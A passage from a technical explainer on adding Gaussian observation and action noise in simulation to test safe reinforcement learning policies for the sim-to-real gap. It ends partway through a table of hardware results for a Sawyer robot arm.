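# Gaussian sensor and actuator noise as a stand-in for the sim-to-real gap in safe reinforcement learning

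## How does safe reinforcement learning in simulation work, and where is the noise added?

Reinforcement learning trains a controller, called a policy, by trial and error. The policy, now usually a neural network, receives an observation (joint angles, speeds, distances to obstacles) and outputs an action, such as a set of motor commands. A reward function scores the result, and over millions of attempts a training algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the total reward.

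Reinforcement learning works by trial and error, which is dangerous when an error can wreck a gearbox or injure a bystander. Safe reinforcement learning therefore measures harm separately, as a cost, and looks for a policy that earns as much reward as possible while keeping the cost under a limit. Most of this work happens in a simulator, where collisions do no damage. But a simulated robot never exactly matches the real one, so a policy that stays under the limit in simulation may exceed it on the real robot. Random noise is an easy and popular stand-in for that difference. At every time step, the simulator adds a small error, usually drawn from a Gaussian distribution, to what the policy observes and to the commands it sends. How well this tests safety depends a good deal on where the noise is added and what the cost is computed from.

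### Reward, cost and the cost limit

In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei propose stating the safety requirement as a numerical constraint instead of subtracting a penalty from the reward for every collision. They argue that a designer can't tell from the size of the penalty how safe the trained policy will be. Too small a penalty leads to unsafe behaviour, and too severe a penalty may prevent the robot from learning anything.

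The formal object is a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. It consists of states s and actions a, a transition rule p(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of each next state, a distribution of starting states, a reward r, a separate cost c and a cost limit d. With π(a | s) for the probability that the policy picks action a in state s, the problem reads

maximise R(π) = E[ Σₜ rₜ ]  subject to  C(π) = E[ Σₜ cₜ ] ≤ d

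where the sums run over one episode (one run of the task from start to finish) and E is the average over many episodes. The sum of the costs over an episode is the constraint cost. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define it with a discount factor that gives later steps less weight, as many papers do. Ray and colleagues use the plain sum, and their cost is 1 on a step with an unsafe interaction and 0 on any other, so the constraint cost simply counts unsafe steps. They set d = 25 for episodes of 1,000 steps, which permits violations on 2.5% of steps. The number stuck: Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Gymnasium*, kept it for their larger set of tasks.

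Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) point out in *SB-TRPO* that a positive limit suits wear or battery use, where a little is tolerable, but is poorly suited to collisions with people. The limit also applies to an average, which can hide large differences between episodes. When they trained a standard algorithm with a limit of zero on a crowded navigation task, 47% of episodes had no violations, yet the mean constraint cost was 42, so the remaining episodes must have averaged roughly 80.

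In nearly every interesting CMDP, some unsafe policy would earn more reward than any safe one. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) prove in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* that in such problems, for a slightly enlarged class of policies, the best permitted policy has an expected cost exactly equal to the limit. If the limit allows 25 unsafe steps and unsafe steps increase reward, the best policy uses all 25. A perfectly trained policy therefore has no margin for noise, and any disturbance that raises its cost puts it over the limit.

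### How PPO-Lagrangian solves the problem

PPO-Lagrangian turns the constrained problem into a series of unconstrained ones. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a widely used algorithm that improves a policy in small steps, keeping each new version close to the last. The Lagrangian variant maximises R(π) − λ(C(π) − d), where the Lagrange multiplier λ ≥ 0 sets the penalty per unit of cost. During training, the algorithm compares the measured cost with the limit d and updates the multiplier using λₖ₊₁ = max(0, λₖ + α(C(πₖ) − d)), where α is a small step size. While the cost exceeds the limit, λ rises and increases the penalty for unsafe behaviour. Once the cost falls below the limit, λ drops and reward again carries more weight in the objective.

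In practice, the cost hovers around the limit rather than settling below it. Spoor and colleagues trained ten runs of PPO-Lagrangian on a task in which a simple robot drives to goals past hazard zones. The average cost was 25.5 with a limit of 25, and 9.1 with a limit of 10. Tightening the limit reduced the average return, meaning total reward, from 22.8 to 6.6. Ji and colleagues found that the cost swings more during training under PPO-Lagrangian than under CPO, which recalculates its penalty from scratch at each update.

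Cost also depends on the implementation. On the same goal task, Ji and colleagues report PPO-Lagrangian at 1.50 times the cost limit in their own implementation and 0.77 times in an older one, or about 37 and 19 unsafe steps against an allowance of 25. These results differ by a factor of two with no added noise. A cost of 35 under noise therefore shows very little about the effect of noise unless the study also reports the cost of the same policy, from the same code, without noise.

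Those numbers come from Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Ray and colleagues' Safety Gym. It offers several simulated robots (a point that drives and turns, a car, a four-legged walker and others), tasks such as reaching goals or pushing a box, and costs for entering hazard zones, touching obstacles or exceeding a speed. *safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021) is more useful for noise because it has built-in settings for disturbances to observations, actions and the physics. It simulates two simplified drones and a cart that balances a pole, with constraints on the state and the control input. According to the paper's comparison of suites, adversaries are the only kind of disturbance in the original Safety Gym, so anyone who wants Gaussian noise there has to write the code for it.

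### The gap and zero-shot transfer

The sim-to-real gap is every difference between the simulator and the physical robot that changes how a policy behaves, such as a motor weaker than its data sheet, a floor with less grip, or a camera that lags. In zero-shot transfer, the policy runs on the robot without any training there. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) gives the safety version of this problem. The policy trains only under the simulator's transition rule but must satisfy C(π) ≤ d under the real robot's rule, which is different and unknown. A policy that meets the limit in simulation may still exceed it on the robot, because the simulated cost can be an underestimate.

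In that formulation, the simulator and the robot differ only in their dynamics, and the policy reads the true state in both. Observation noise represents sensor error, which the formulation leaves out. Whether results from the suites transfer to physical robots remains open. Ji and colleagues name this transfer as future work, so a low cost in Safety Gymnasium does not show that a policy would be safe on a physical robot.

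### One control step with noise

Suppose that the simulator holds the true state sₜ and that the actuator accepts commands between −1 and +1. A noisy step then goes like this:

1. The policy sees oₜ = sₜ + ηₜ, where the observation noise ηₜ comes from N(0, σₒ²), a Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation σₒ.
2. The policy chooses an action aₜ from π(· | oₜ).
3. The simulator executes uₜ = clip(aₜ + ξₜ, −1, +1), where the action noise ξₜ comes from N(0, σₐ²) and clip cuts off anything outside the actuator's range.
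4. The physics produces sₜ₊₁ from p(· | sₜ, uₜ), and the simulator records the reward and the cost.

With several sensors or motors, each channel gets its own noise draw. Step 4 starts from the true state sₜ, not the noisy observation oₜ, because the robot moves from where it actually is.

Observation noise can thus do harm only through the policy. The simplest controller, aₜ = −K·oₜ, pushes back in proportion to the reading. Substituting oₜ = sₜ + ηₜ gives aₜ = −K·sₜ − K·ηₜ, so the noise reaches the motor multiplied by the gain K. With a gain of 20 per metre, a position error of 0.01 m becomes a command error of 0.2, a tenth of the actuator's range. A policy can learn to reduce this error by reacting less sharply to its readings. In Liu and colleagues' bounds for worst-case errors, which express this more generally, the extra cost shrinks to zero as the policy becomes insensitive to its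 input. A policy can't reduce action noise this way, because the noise is added after the policy has chosen its action. It can only correct the consequences on later steps.

Clipping biases the noise when the policy works near its actuator limits. If the policy already commands full power, aₜ = +1, clipping removes every positive draw of ξₜ but keeps the negative ones. The average executed command is then 1 − 0.4σₐ, or about 4% below full power when σₐ = 0.1, even though ξₜ itself has zero mean. Such a policy is therefore controlling a robot with slightly weaker motors, in addition to the random variation in its commands.

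Action noise is also easy to confuse with the policy's own randomness. Wagner and colleagues follow a common default in which the network outputs the mean of a Gaussian and the algorithm explores by sampling actions from that Gaussian. Training can shrink the Gaussian's spread, but the action noise ξₜ is part of the simulated robot and stays at the size the experimenter set. The two spreads add in quadrature, so with an exploration spread of 0.3, action noise of 0.1 raises the total only to √(0.09 + 0.01) ≈ 0.32, which will barely affect the policy during training. If the experimenter then tests the policy with exploration switched off, only the action noise of 0.1 remains.

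### Which state does the cost use?

When noise is added to the observation, the cost is usually still computed from the true state. Liu and colleagues state explicitly that their perturbation changes the policy's input but not the true states or the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). The software tends to work the same way. In Safety Gym, the simulator returns the cost separately from the observation, so adding noise to the observation does not alter the cost it returns.

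Computing the cost from the noisy reading instead creates false violations. A robot standing still on the safe side of a boundary incurs a cost whenever a large error puts its reading across, and a robot that has crossed sometimes incurs none. The reported cost therefore changes with σₒ even if the behaviour does not. During training, PPO-Lagrangian also raises λ in response to the false violations, so the policy retreats from a boundary it was not crossing. This extra caution may sometimes be useful, but nobody chose how much of it to add.

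Yuan and colleagues allow constraints on the control input, such as a maximum force. The cost for such a constraint can similarly be computed from either the action the policy outputs, aₜ, or the action the motor applies, uₜ. Noise makes these differ, so researchers who limit torque should state which one they constrain.

### What a σ of 0.05 means

What a noise standard deviation of 0.05 means depends on the units of the signal. It is 5 cm for a position in metres, about 3 degrees for an angle in radians, and 5% of full power for a command between −1 and +1, the range to which Ray and colleagues scale all actions. In safe-control-gym, the cart-pole's action is a force and a drone's is a thrust, so in physical units the standard deviation of the action noise, σₐ, would be in newtons.

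Noise levels are harder to interpret for observations, because training code often rescales them. A common method divides each channel by its running standard deviation. If the simulator adds noise after this rescaling, σₒ = 0.05 means 5% of the channel's standard deviation. That is 10 cm for a robot whose position has a standard deviation of 2 m, but 5 mm for one whose position has a standard deviation of 10 cm. The standard deviation changes as the policy learns, so the same σₒ can represent different sensor errors early and late in training.

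The way angles are encoded can also make the noise unrealistic. Ray and colleagues represent an angle θ by the pair (sin θ, cos θ) to avoid a jump at 360 degrees. Adding independent noise to the two numbers gives pairs that don't correspond to any angle, an error that an angle sensor could not produce.

A description of the noise should also include the time step, because the same noise setting is a different test at a different control rate. The one-dimensional drone of Yuan and colleagues obeys z̈ = T/m − g, with height z, thrust T, mass m and gravity g. If fresh thrust noise of size σₐ arrives every Δ seconds and nothing corrects for it, the vertical speed drifts by about (σₐ/m)·√(τΔ) after τ seconds. Running the controller ten times faster therefore cuts the drift from the same σₐ to about a third, because more of the independent errors cancel.

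### Noise in training, in testing, or in both

In papers, "robustness to noise" often refers to any of three experiments that measure different things. Here, cost(x, y) is the constraint cost of a policy trained at noise level x and tested at noise level y.

Adding noise only in training gives cost(σ, 0). This setup tests whether training with noise helps the policy learn, for instance by pushing it to keep further from the boundary. Training with noise and then deploying on hardware also belongs here, except that the robot's own errors replace the zero.

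Adding noise only in testing gives cost(0, σ), a stress test of a finished policy. Because λ is fixed after training, nothing pulls the cost back towards the limit. Yuan and colleagues ran a similar test on the cart-pole, but measured control performance rather than constraint cost. They applied white noise, meaning zero-mean noise drawn independently at every step, to the actions of several controllers. One had been trained with varying pole lengths and another against an adversary that learned to disturb the inputs. The adversarially trained policy performed well under input noise but less well with a pole of the wrong length, so even on this small system, robustness to one disturbance did not carry over to the other.

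With noise in both training and evaluation, the result is cost(σ, σ). PPO-Lagrangian measures its cost under the training noise and adjusts λ until that cost is near the limit d. If it succeeds, cost(σ, σ) will be near 25 for both small and larger σ, and a graph of cost against noise will be flat. The effect of the noise appears instead in lower reward, or in a policy that attempts less of its task. A flat graph therefore shows that the optimiser met the limit on a noisier problem, but it doesn't show that the policy would tolerate a disturbance it had not trained on.

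All of these comparisons need cost(0, 0) as a reference, because a policy that exceeds the cost limit under noise may also exceed it without noise.

### Noise per step, noise per episode and changes to the physics

Instead of drawing new noise at every step, a simulator can draw an error b once at the start of an episode and add it to every reading, giving sₜ + b, as if the sensor were mounted slightly crooked. Across many episodes, b may have the same Gaussian distribution as the per-step noise ηₜ, so a summary that gives only "Gaussian noise, σ = 0.05" fits both. Within an episode, a policy with some memory can filter out most of the per-step noise, since the average of 100 independent errors has a standard deviation of σ/10. Averaging doesn't reduce b, because the error is the same in every reading.

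Changes to the dynamics are something else again. Yuan and colleagues keep them apart in their software, with one setting for noise on actions, one for noise on observations, one for random masses and lengths, and one for outside forces such as wind. The drone equation makes the difference visible. Action noise gives z̈ = (T + ξₜ)/m − g, an extra push of ξₜ/m that changes sign at random. A wrong mass m′ gives z̈ = T/m′ − g, an error that points the same way on every step and grows with the thrust. Domain randomization, which redraws such physical parameters for each episode, is a method of this latter kind. (As and colleagues write ξ for those parameters, so the same letter can stand for two very different things in neighbouring papers.)

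### A robot and a line

In a simple example, a robot has to hold a set distance m from a line on the floor for 1,000 steps. Let xₜ be its true distance from the line, positive on the permitted side. Each step with xₜ < 0 incurs a cost of 1, and all other steps incur no cost. The cost limit is 25, as in Safety Gym. The reward is higher the closer the robot works to the line, so the robot has a reason not to retreat to the far wall.

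The distance m is the robot's safety margin. Its actual position is xₜ = m + eₜ, where eₜ is the error in holding position, and it crosses the line when eₜ falls below −m. The expected constraint cost is the sum over all steps of the probability of that event:

C = Σₜ P(eₜ < −m)

To keep C at or below 25, the probability of being across the line must average no more than 2.5% per step. Action noise affects eₜ directly, while observation noise affects it by making the robot steer to correct errors that don't exist. In both cases, the cost depends on the true xₜ.

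The robot can meet the limit in very different ways. It might cross the line 25 times in every episode, for one step each time, or cross once and stay over for 25 steps. Or it might never cross the line in 39 episodes out of 40 and spend the entire fortieth over it.

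## Why is Gaussian noise used, and how is its size chosen?

In the line example, the robot's constraint cost depends on how often its position error eₜ falls below −m. Researchers usually simulate that error with a Gaussian distribution, and they give four reasons for doing so. Sums of many small errors tend towards a Gaussian, a Gaussian needs only one number per channel, random noise stops a policy from relying on the simulator's exact behaviour, and noise smooths what the policy learns. Only the first two reasons support the Gaussian shape in particular, since the other two would hold for almost any zero-mean noise of the same size.

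### Many small errors

By the central limit theorem, the sum of many independent errors approaches a Gaussian if none of them dominates, whatever their individual distributions. For example, the error in a position reading might combine electrical noise, rounding, vibration of the mount and small timing errors. If these are independent and similar in size, their total will look Gaussian.

The Gaussian approximation is good in the middle of the distribution but poor in the tails, where violations happen. For example, the sum of twelve independent errors, each spread evenly between −0.5 and +0.5, has a standard deviation of 1. The sum exceeds 2 with probability 2.23%, compared with 2.28% for a Gaussian, so the Gaussian is accurate enough for a limit of 25 unsafe steps in 1,000. But the sum exceeds 4 only about once in 117,000 draws, compared with once in 32,000 for the Gaussian. The Gaussian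 therefore overestimates the probability of an event this rare, such as a collision that should almost never happen, by a factor of nearly four.

In that example, the Gaussian overstates the danger. With real sensors it often understates the danger, because one large cause of error dominates. *DeXtreme* (Handa, Allshire and colleagues, 2022) trained a four-fingered robot hand to turn a cube, using three cameras to estimate the cube's pose (its position and orientation). When the fingers hid the cube, the estimate sometimes jumped. Gaussian noise fitted to ordinary readings would almost never produce such a jump, so *DeXtreme* simulated jumps separately by occasionally replacing the pose with a completely random one.

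The assumption that noise is independent across sensors can also fail. Meeden (1998) found in *Bridging The Gap Between Robot Simulations And Reality* that some groups of robot sensors give highly correlated responses, and that adding correlated noise to the simulation improved transfer to the robot.

### One number per channel

Zero-mean Gaussian noise has one setting per channel, the standard deviation. The policy in DeXtreme receives 50 numbers, so independent noise needs at most 50 settings. Describing how the 50 errors vary together would bring the total to 1,275.

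Adding Gaussian noise is less work than improving the simulator's physics. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) fitted 264 parameter values of their simulator to recorded movements of a five-fingered Shadow robot hand, but specified the Gaussian noise on observations and actions with eleven numbers.

The noise model could be this simple partly because Andrychowicz and colleagues chose sensors that suited it. The Shadow hand has built-in touch and joint sensors, but they withheld these from the policy and tracked the fingertips by motion capture instead. A touch sensor's reading, for example, shifts with air pressure, temperature and the shape of the contact, so its error depends on what the hand is doing and can't be described by a single standard deviation. A team that can't swap its sensors may find that one standard deviation per channel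 fits much less well.

### The Khepera experiments

A simulator without randomness repeats itself exactly, and a policy can come to depend on that. The classic demonstration is by Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (1995), in *Noise and the Reality Gap*. In a review of the field, Muratore, Ramos and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, call it arguably the first sim-to-real transfer in robotics. (The "arguably" is needed, since Jakobi and colleagues themselves describe several earlier attempts, with mixed success.)

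The robot was a Khepera, a two-wheeled cylinder 5.8 cm across with eight infrared sensors. Jakobi and colleagues measured how its sensors and motors behaved and built a simulation from the data. They used a genetic algorithm rather than reinforcement learning, evolving small neural networks by repeatedly recombining and altering the ones that scored well. One task was to cover ground in a small arena without hitting obstacles, and the other was to drive towards a lamp.

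They evolved controllers at three noise levels: no noise, roughly Gaussian noise with the standard deviation they had measured on the robot, and the same noise with the standard deviation doubled. Each task and level got five evolutionary runs, thirty in all. They then loaded the controllers onto the real Khepera and scored, out of ten, how closely its behaviour matched the simulation. The averages were:

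| Noise in the simulation | Obstacle avoidance | Light seeking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| As measured on the robot | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Twice as measured | 6.8 | 5.4 |

Controllers transferred best at the measured noise level on both tasks. This evidence is only suggestive, because each average covers just five controllers and the researchers scored them by eye. Individual scores also overlap considerably, ranging from 6 to 10 at the measured level, 4 to 8 without noise and 2 to 8 with double noise. The Khepera was also an easy case, since its motors are extremely accurate and Jakobi and colleagues thought it was probably far easier to simulate than many other robots.

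One controller, evolved without noise, avoided obstacles by always turning exactly 90 degrees, which kept it circling the simulated arena indefinitely. It was blind on one side, but that never mattered in simulation. Real turns are never exact, so the real robot drifted out of its circuit and hit things. If each turn has an independent error of about 2 degrees, the heading is off by about 10 degrees after 25 turns.

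The other failure came from too much noise in simulation, which the controller had learned to depend on. This light-seeker used two sensors, each driving the wheel on the opposite side. When the robot faced the lamp squarely, both readings fell just short of the level that would move the wheels. In simulation, the doubled noise kept pushing both readings over that level together, so the robot drove forward. With less noise from the real sensors, the robot scored 2. It jittered from side to side, crept towards the lamp and sometimes backed into the wall.

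In *Bi-Manual Manipulation and Attachment via Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning*, Kataoka, Seyed Ghasemipour and colleagues (2022) make the same argument for reinforcement learning. They trained two robot arms to pick up a pair of blocks and join them by magnets. They write that noise keeps the policy from learning very agile movements that depend on quirks of the simulator's physics. That is plausible, but their experiments compare a simulator with noise, acceleration limits and penalties for excessive force against one with none of these, so the limits and penalties alone could have slowed the arms down.

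Noise only stops the policy from exploiting simulator errors in ways that require precision. If the simulated floor has too much grip, for example, adding noise doesn't change that, and the policy can still rely on the extra grip.

### How action noise smooths the objective

The smoothing effect can be derived in a few lines. Let Q(s, a) be the expected total reward after the motors execute action a in state s and the policy then carries on as usual, with the noise on later steps included. The policy chooses a, but the motors execute a + ξ. Suppose that the components of ξ are independent, with mean zero and variance σ². A Taylor expansion gives

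Q(s, a + ξ) ≈ Q(s, a) + gᵀξ + ½ ξᵀHξ

where g is the gradient of Q with respect to the action and H is the matrix of its second derivatives. Now average over the noise. The term gᵀξ vanishes because ξ has mean zero. In the last term, products of two different components average to zero and each squared component averages to σ². What remains is

E[Q(s, a + ξ)] ≈ Q(s, a) + (σ²/2)·tr(H)

where tr(H), the trace, is the sum of the second derivatives along each action channel. At a peak of Q these are zero or negative, so noise lowers the expected reward, and it lowers it more at a sharp peak than at a broad one. Training therefore favours actions whose neighbours are also good.

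Suppose a robot can steer through a narrow gap or take a longer way round. Let Q = 10 − 200(a − a₁)² near the best steering command for the gap, and Q = 9 − 10(a − a₂)² near the best one for the detour. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ on the command, the expected values at the two peaks become 10 − 200σ² and 9 − 10σ². At σ = 0.05 the gap is still the better choice, with a value of 9.5 against just under 9 for the detour. At σ = 0.1 the detour is better, with 8.9 against 8. Noise changes the decision only when σ is above about 0.073.

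The formula no longer contains the gradient, so noise on a steep but straight slope causes no loss on average, because gains on one side cancel losses on the other. The derivation also doesn't require the noise to be Gaussian. Uniform noise between −1.73σ and +1.73σ has the same variance and gives the same result.

PPO's exploration already smooths in this way. With the exploration spread of 0.3 from the earlier example, action noise of 0.1 strengthens the smoothing by only 11%. The added noise matters more late in training, when exploration has shrunk.

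### Noise on the input

Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, worked out what noise on the input does in supervised learning, where a network y(x) learns to reproduce a target t. With one input and one output, and noise of variance σ² on x, the same kind of expansion gives

E[½(y(x + ξ) − t)²] ≈ ½(y − t)² + (σ²/2)·[(y′)² + (y − t)·y″]

Near the best fit, y(x) is close to the average target for that x, so the term with (y − t) averages out to this order. The remaining term penalises (y′)², which measures how strongly the output changes with the input. This is a Tikhonov regulariser, a standard penalty that favours smooth functions. For small noise, training on noisy inputs therefore has the same solution as training on clean inputs with this penalty added.

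The expansion also works for a policy π that receives a noisy observation s + η. In one dimension, writing Q_a and Q_aa for the first and second derivatives of Q with respect to the action,

E[Q(s, π(s + η))] ≈ Q(s, π(s)) + (σₒ²/2)·[(π′)²·Q_aa + Q_a·π″]

If the policy already picks nearly the best action, Q_a is close to zero and the last term is negligible. The rest is the action-noise formula with σₒ|π′| in place of σ. For the proportional controller described earlier, |π′| is the gain K. Observation noise therefore favors policies that react more gently, especially where small action errors do the most harm.

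Bishop's proof covers supervised learning, and applying it to a policy is only an analogy. A policy that reacts more gently also ends up in different states, which the formula leaves out. A policy with memory can also handle noise by averaging several readings, without lowering its gain.

### Contacts and hard boundaries

Both approximations need Q to curve steadily across the range that the noise covers. Contact breaks this condition, because Q can jump or bend so sharply there that it has no second derivative. For example, a table exerts no force on a gripper 1 mm above it, but 2 mm lower the gripper is pressing into the surface.

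A cost that is 0 on one side of a line and 1 on the other jumps at the line. Suppose that an action places the robot on the zero-cost side, at distance a = 5 cm from the line, and that noise with σ = 5 cm shifts it. The cost is flat at that point, so its second derivative with respect to a is zero and the formula predicts that noise adds no cost. But the noise carries the robot across the line 16% of the time, which makes the expected cost 0.16.

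The exact expression has no such trouble:

E[Q(s, a + ξ)] = ∫ Q(s, a + ξ) p(ξ) dξ

Here p is the probability density of the noise. The integral is a convolution, a weighted average of Q over the neighbouring actions. Reed, Marks and Oh (1992), in *An Equivalence between Sigmoidal Gain Scaling and Training*, describe the same effect for noisy inputs, where the network in effect learns the target convolved with the noise density. They also point out that training needs many more samples to average over the noise.

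Convolving the cost with the Gaussian turns the jump into a ramp a few σ wide, which can help training. Without noise, a robot 5 cm from the line incurs no cost, so moving farther away doesn't improve its score. With noise, moving back to 6 cm lowers the chance of crossing from 16% to 12%, a difference the algorithm can measure. But the experimenter sets the ramp's width by choosing σ. If the real robot's error is larger, the policy will have learned to keep too short a distance from the line.

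Actuator limits cause another exception, because the clipping bias described earlier keeps the gradient term from cancelling. At full power, this bias changes the expected value by −0.4σ·Q_a. Since that change is proportional to σ instead of σ², it can easily outweigh the smoothing term when the noise is small.

### Measuring the noise on the robot

The obvious way to size the noise is to record the real sensor's output and compute its standard deviation, and Muratore and colleagues recommend starting this way. They think the noise should match the precision of the robot's state estimation, since too little is pointless and too much makes learning fail.

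Kataoka and colleagues took roughly this approach, basing the noise's standard deviation on recorded positions of the real blocks, which cameras tracked using printed markers. They set it to 10 mm for position and 0.025 rad (1.4 degrees) for orientation. On the robot, they fed the raw estimates to the policy without filtering them.

Noise of 10 mm is large for this task, because the blocks are 19 mm wide and the magnets have to come within 1 mm of each other in simulation. If the 10 mm applies along each axis, the estimated position is off by 16 mm on average. The task is feasible partly because the policy also receives the observations from the previous eight steps. For a stationary block, averaging nine independent readings would reduce the error to 3.3 mm per axis. Once a gripper holds the block, the arm's joint angles presumably provide the remaining information about its position.

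In the modified simulator, the success rate on the joining task passed 90% after 1.8 billion steps, compared with 280 million without the noise and the other changes. It is unclear how much of the slowdown was due to the noise. Andrychowicz and colleagues found that training stayed slow when they removed observation noise but kept the other randomizations, because most of the training time went into coping with varied physics.

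A standard deviation also misses any constant error, because it measures scatter around the average reading. If a camera places the block 5 mm too far left in every frame, the average shifts by 5 mm but the standard deviation stays the same. Finding such an error requires a second, more accurate instrument. Andrychowicz and colleagues used motion capture to check their camera-based estimate, which was off by an average of 9.3 mm and 5.0 degrees on 992 real samples. On images from the renderer used in training, the average error was only 3.1 mm and 2.7 degrees, so sizing the noise from simulated images would have set the position error at about a third of its real value.

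They did not strictly match their own noise levels to the sensors' real error. They report that the camera's error was larger than the noise used in training, and that the policy still worked. The per-step noise on fingertip positions, by contrast, was 2 mm, a hundred times the motion-capture system's rated error of about 0.02 mm.

### Letting the simulator choose the size

DeXtreme replaces the fixed standard deviation with a range that grows during training. For an observation or action x, the noise function is

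f(x) = x + δ + ε,  with δ ~ N(0, v(p)), ε ~ N(0, v(q)) and v(a) = exp(a²) − 1

The simulator draws δ once per episode, so δ is a bias, like the crooked sensor described earlier. It draws ε afresh at every step, so ε is white noise. Andrychowicz and colleagues had already combined the two kinds, with fixed sizes. For small values, v(a) is close to a², so p and q nearly equal the standard deviations. A setting of 0.04 gives a standard deviation of 0.04, and a setting of 0.48 gives 0.51.

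Each episode gets its own p and q, drawn uniformly from a range that starts at 0 to 0.04. A procedure called automatic domain randomization then adjusts the range, along with those for friction, delays and other parameters:

1. The simulator reserves 40% of its parallel environments for testing. In each of these it fixes one parameter at the edge of its current range and draws the others as usual.
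2. It counts how many target orientations in a row the hand reaches, and collects 256 such results for each edge.
3. If their average is above 20, it widens the range at that edge by a fixed step. If the average is below 5, it narrows the range. Otherwise it leaves the range alone.

By the end of training, the upper limits on observation noise had grown to 0.12 for the per-episode part and 0.14 for the per-step part. The limits on action noise had grown to 0.32 for the per-episode part and 0.48 for the per-step part, which was twelve times the per-step part's starting value.

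These final values show how much noise the policy could handle on this task, not how large any sensor's or motor's error is. The procedure also checks only for successes, so in a CMDP the range could keep widening while the constraint cost rose, unless the designer added a test on that cost.

The 0.48 may also have less effect than its size suggests. Handa and colleagues smooth the policy's commands with a moving average that gives the newest command a weight of 0.15 by the end of training. If the noise enters before this filter, less than a third of the per-step noise reaches the joints, while the per-episode bias passes through in full and would then be the larger of the two.

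Handa and colleagues stress that their scheme gives some environments no noise at all, which they found important because nobody adds artificial noise when the policy runs on the robot. Without such environments, a policy can come to depend on noise, like the Khepera that needed it to drive forward. They don't state what fraction of environments is noise-free, and it is hard to work out. As printed, the formula gives exactly zero noise only when p or q is exactly zero. A uniform draw practically never hits zero, but the tests at the lower edge of the range do. With 20 adjustable parameters there are 40 edges, and each would get 1% of the environments. Nearly noise-free episodes are more common. With a range of 0 to 0.14, about 7% of draws fall below 0.01.

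### Noise settings in a recent safety benchmark

Sometimes the noise is meant to add risk to a simulation rather than to represent a robot. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) proposes a method for managing risk and tests it on *Safety-Gymnasium*'s simulated robots. The simulation is deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same result, and there is little risk to manage. The paper therefore adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to every action, in both training and evaluation. In the earlier notation, it measures cost(0.05, 0.05).

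The settings of the four projects compare as follows:

| Work | Signal | Drawn per episode | Drawn per step | Basis for the size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andrychowicz and colleagues | Fingertip position | 1 mm | 2 mm | Noise expected on the robot |
| | Object position | 5 mm | 1 mm | |
| | Object orientation | 0.1 rad | 0.1 rad | |
| | Action | 1.5% of range | 5% of range | Imperfect actuation |
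| Kataoka and colleagues | Block position | none stated | 10 mm | Recorded tracking data |
| | Block orientation | none stated | 0.025 rad | |
| Handa and colleagues | Observations | up to 0.12 | up to 0.14 | Automatic widening |
| | Actions | up to 0.32 | up to 0.48 | |
| *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* | Action | none stated | 0.05 | Makes a deterministic task random |

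Noise sizes given as a percentage of the action range are easy to misread. The 2025 paper describes 0.05 as 5% of the action range, but its actions run from −1 to +1, so 0.05 is 2.5% of the range. Andrychowicz and colleagues also scale actions to between −1 and +1 and give their per-step noise as 5% of the range, which could mean a standard deviation of 0.05 or 0.1. Because the smoothing term grows with σ², noise of 0.1 would have four times the effect on training that 0.05 would.

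## Does training with noise help a policy work on a real robot?

Training with noise can help a great deal on a real robot. In the two clearest hardware comparisons, adding random forces in simulation raised a robot arm's success at pushing a puck from 4 of 21 attempts to 17, and adding observation noise raised a pair of arms' success at an assembly task from 2 of 20 attempts to 10. Both comparisons changed only the noise, as Jakobi and colleagues had done with the Khepera robot. Most other hardware tests changed something else as well, and they mostly measured task completion, not constraint cost.

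### Random forces on a robot arm

Valassakis, Ding and Johns (2020), in *Crossing the Gap*, set out to find which sim-to-real methods work in practice. They used a Sawyer arm with seven joints, controlled ten times a second, and gave it three tasks:

- Reaching: move the gripper to a point 2.5 cm above a target on the table within 6 seconds. The arm has to end up within 1 cm of the point.
- Pushing: push a puck across the table to a goal within 8 seconds, ending within 3 cm.
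- Sliding: tilt a cardboard plate, using only the last two joints, so that a puck slides to within 2.3 cm of a goal. The puck can fall off the plate.

Each policy trained entirely in simulation, under one of four regimes. The first had no randomization and used a single set of simulator parameters, some of which Valassakis and colleagues had fitted to the real arm's movements. The second, domain randomization, varied masses, friction, controller gains and many other parameters. The third, random force injection, kept the fitted parameters and applied random forces to the simulated bodies. The fourth combined these forces with observation noise and delayed observations.

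The random force f_r enters the simulator's equation of motion directly:

M(q)·v̇ + c(q, v) = [0; τ] + Σₖ Jₖ(q)ᵀfₖ + f_r

Here q and v are the positions and velocities of everything that moves, M is the mass matrix, and c contains the internal forces, such as gravity. The motors supply the torques τ, and the zeros are for coordinates that have no motor, such as the puck's. Each fₖ is an external force, such as a contact force, and Jₖᵀ converts it into the coordinates of q. The simulator draws a new f_r at every time step from a uniform distribution with mean zero.

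The random force is therefore white noise, similar to action noise. If a policy commanded torques directly, adding f_r to a motorised joint would be the same as adding noise to its action, apart from clipping at the actuator limits. In these experiments the policy commands velocities, so the force acts below the velocity controller, which corrects part of the disturbance. The force can also push the puck directly, which noise on the arm's commands can't do. Solving the equation for v̇ shows that f_r adds a random acceleration M⁻¹f_r. Each coordinate needs its own force range because a force that hardly disturbs the arm can send a light puck across the table.

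This leaves 7 to 13 ranges to set, depending on the task, compared with 31 to 67 parameters for domain randomization. Observation noise and delay add another 2 to 7. For each task, the researchers guessed initial ranges, ran a simple scripted controller on both the real and the simulated arm, and adjusted the ranges until the simulated movements varied about as much as the real ones. After training the policies and testing them on the robot, they allowed themselves at most two further adjustments.

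Each policy made seven real attempts per goal, with three goals for reaching and for pushing and one for sliding. For policies that see only the current observation, the reported rates correspond to these counts:

| Training regime | Reaching, successes in 21 | Pushing, successes in 21 | Sliding, successes in 7 | Sliding, falls in 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No randomization | 4 | 4 | 0 | 7 |
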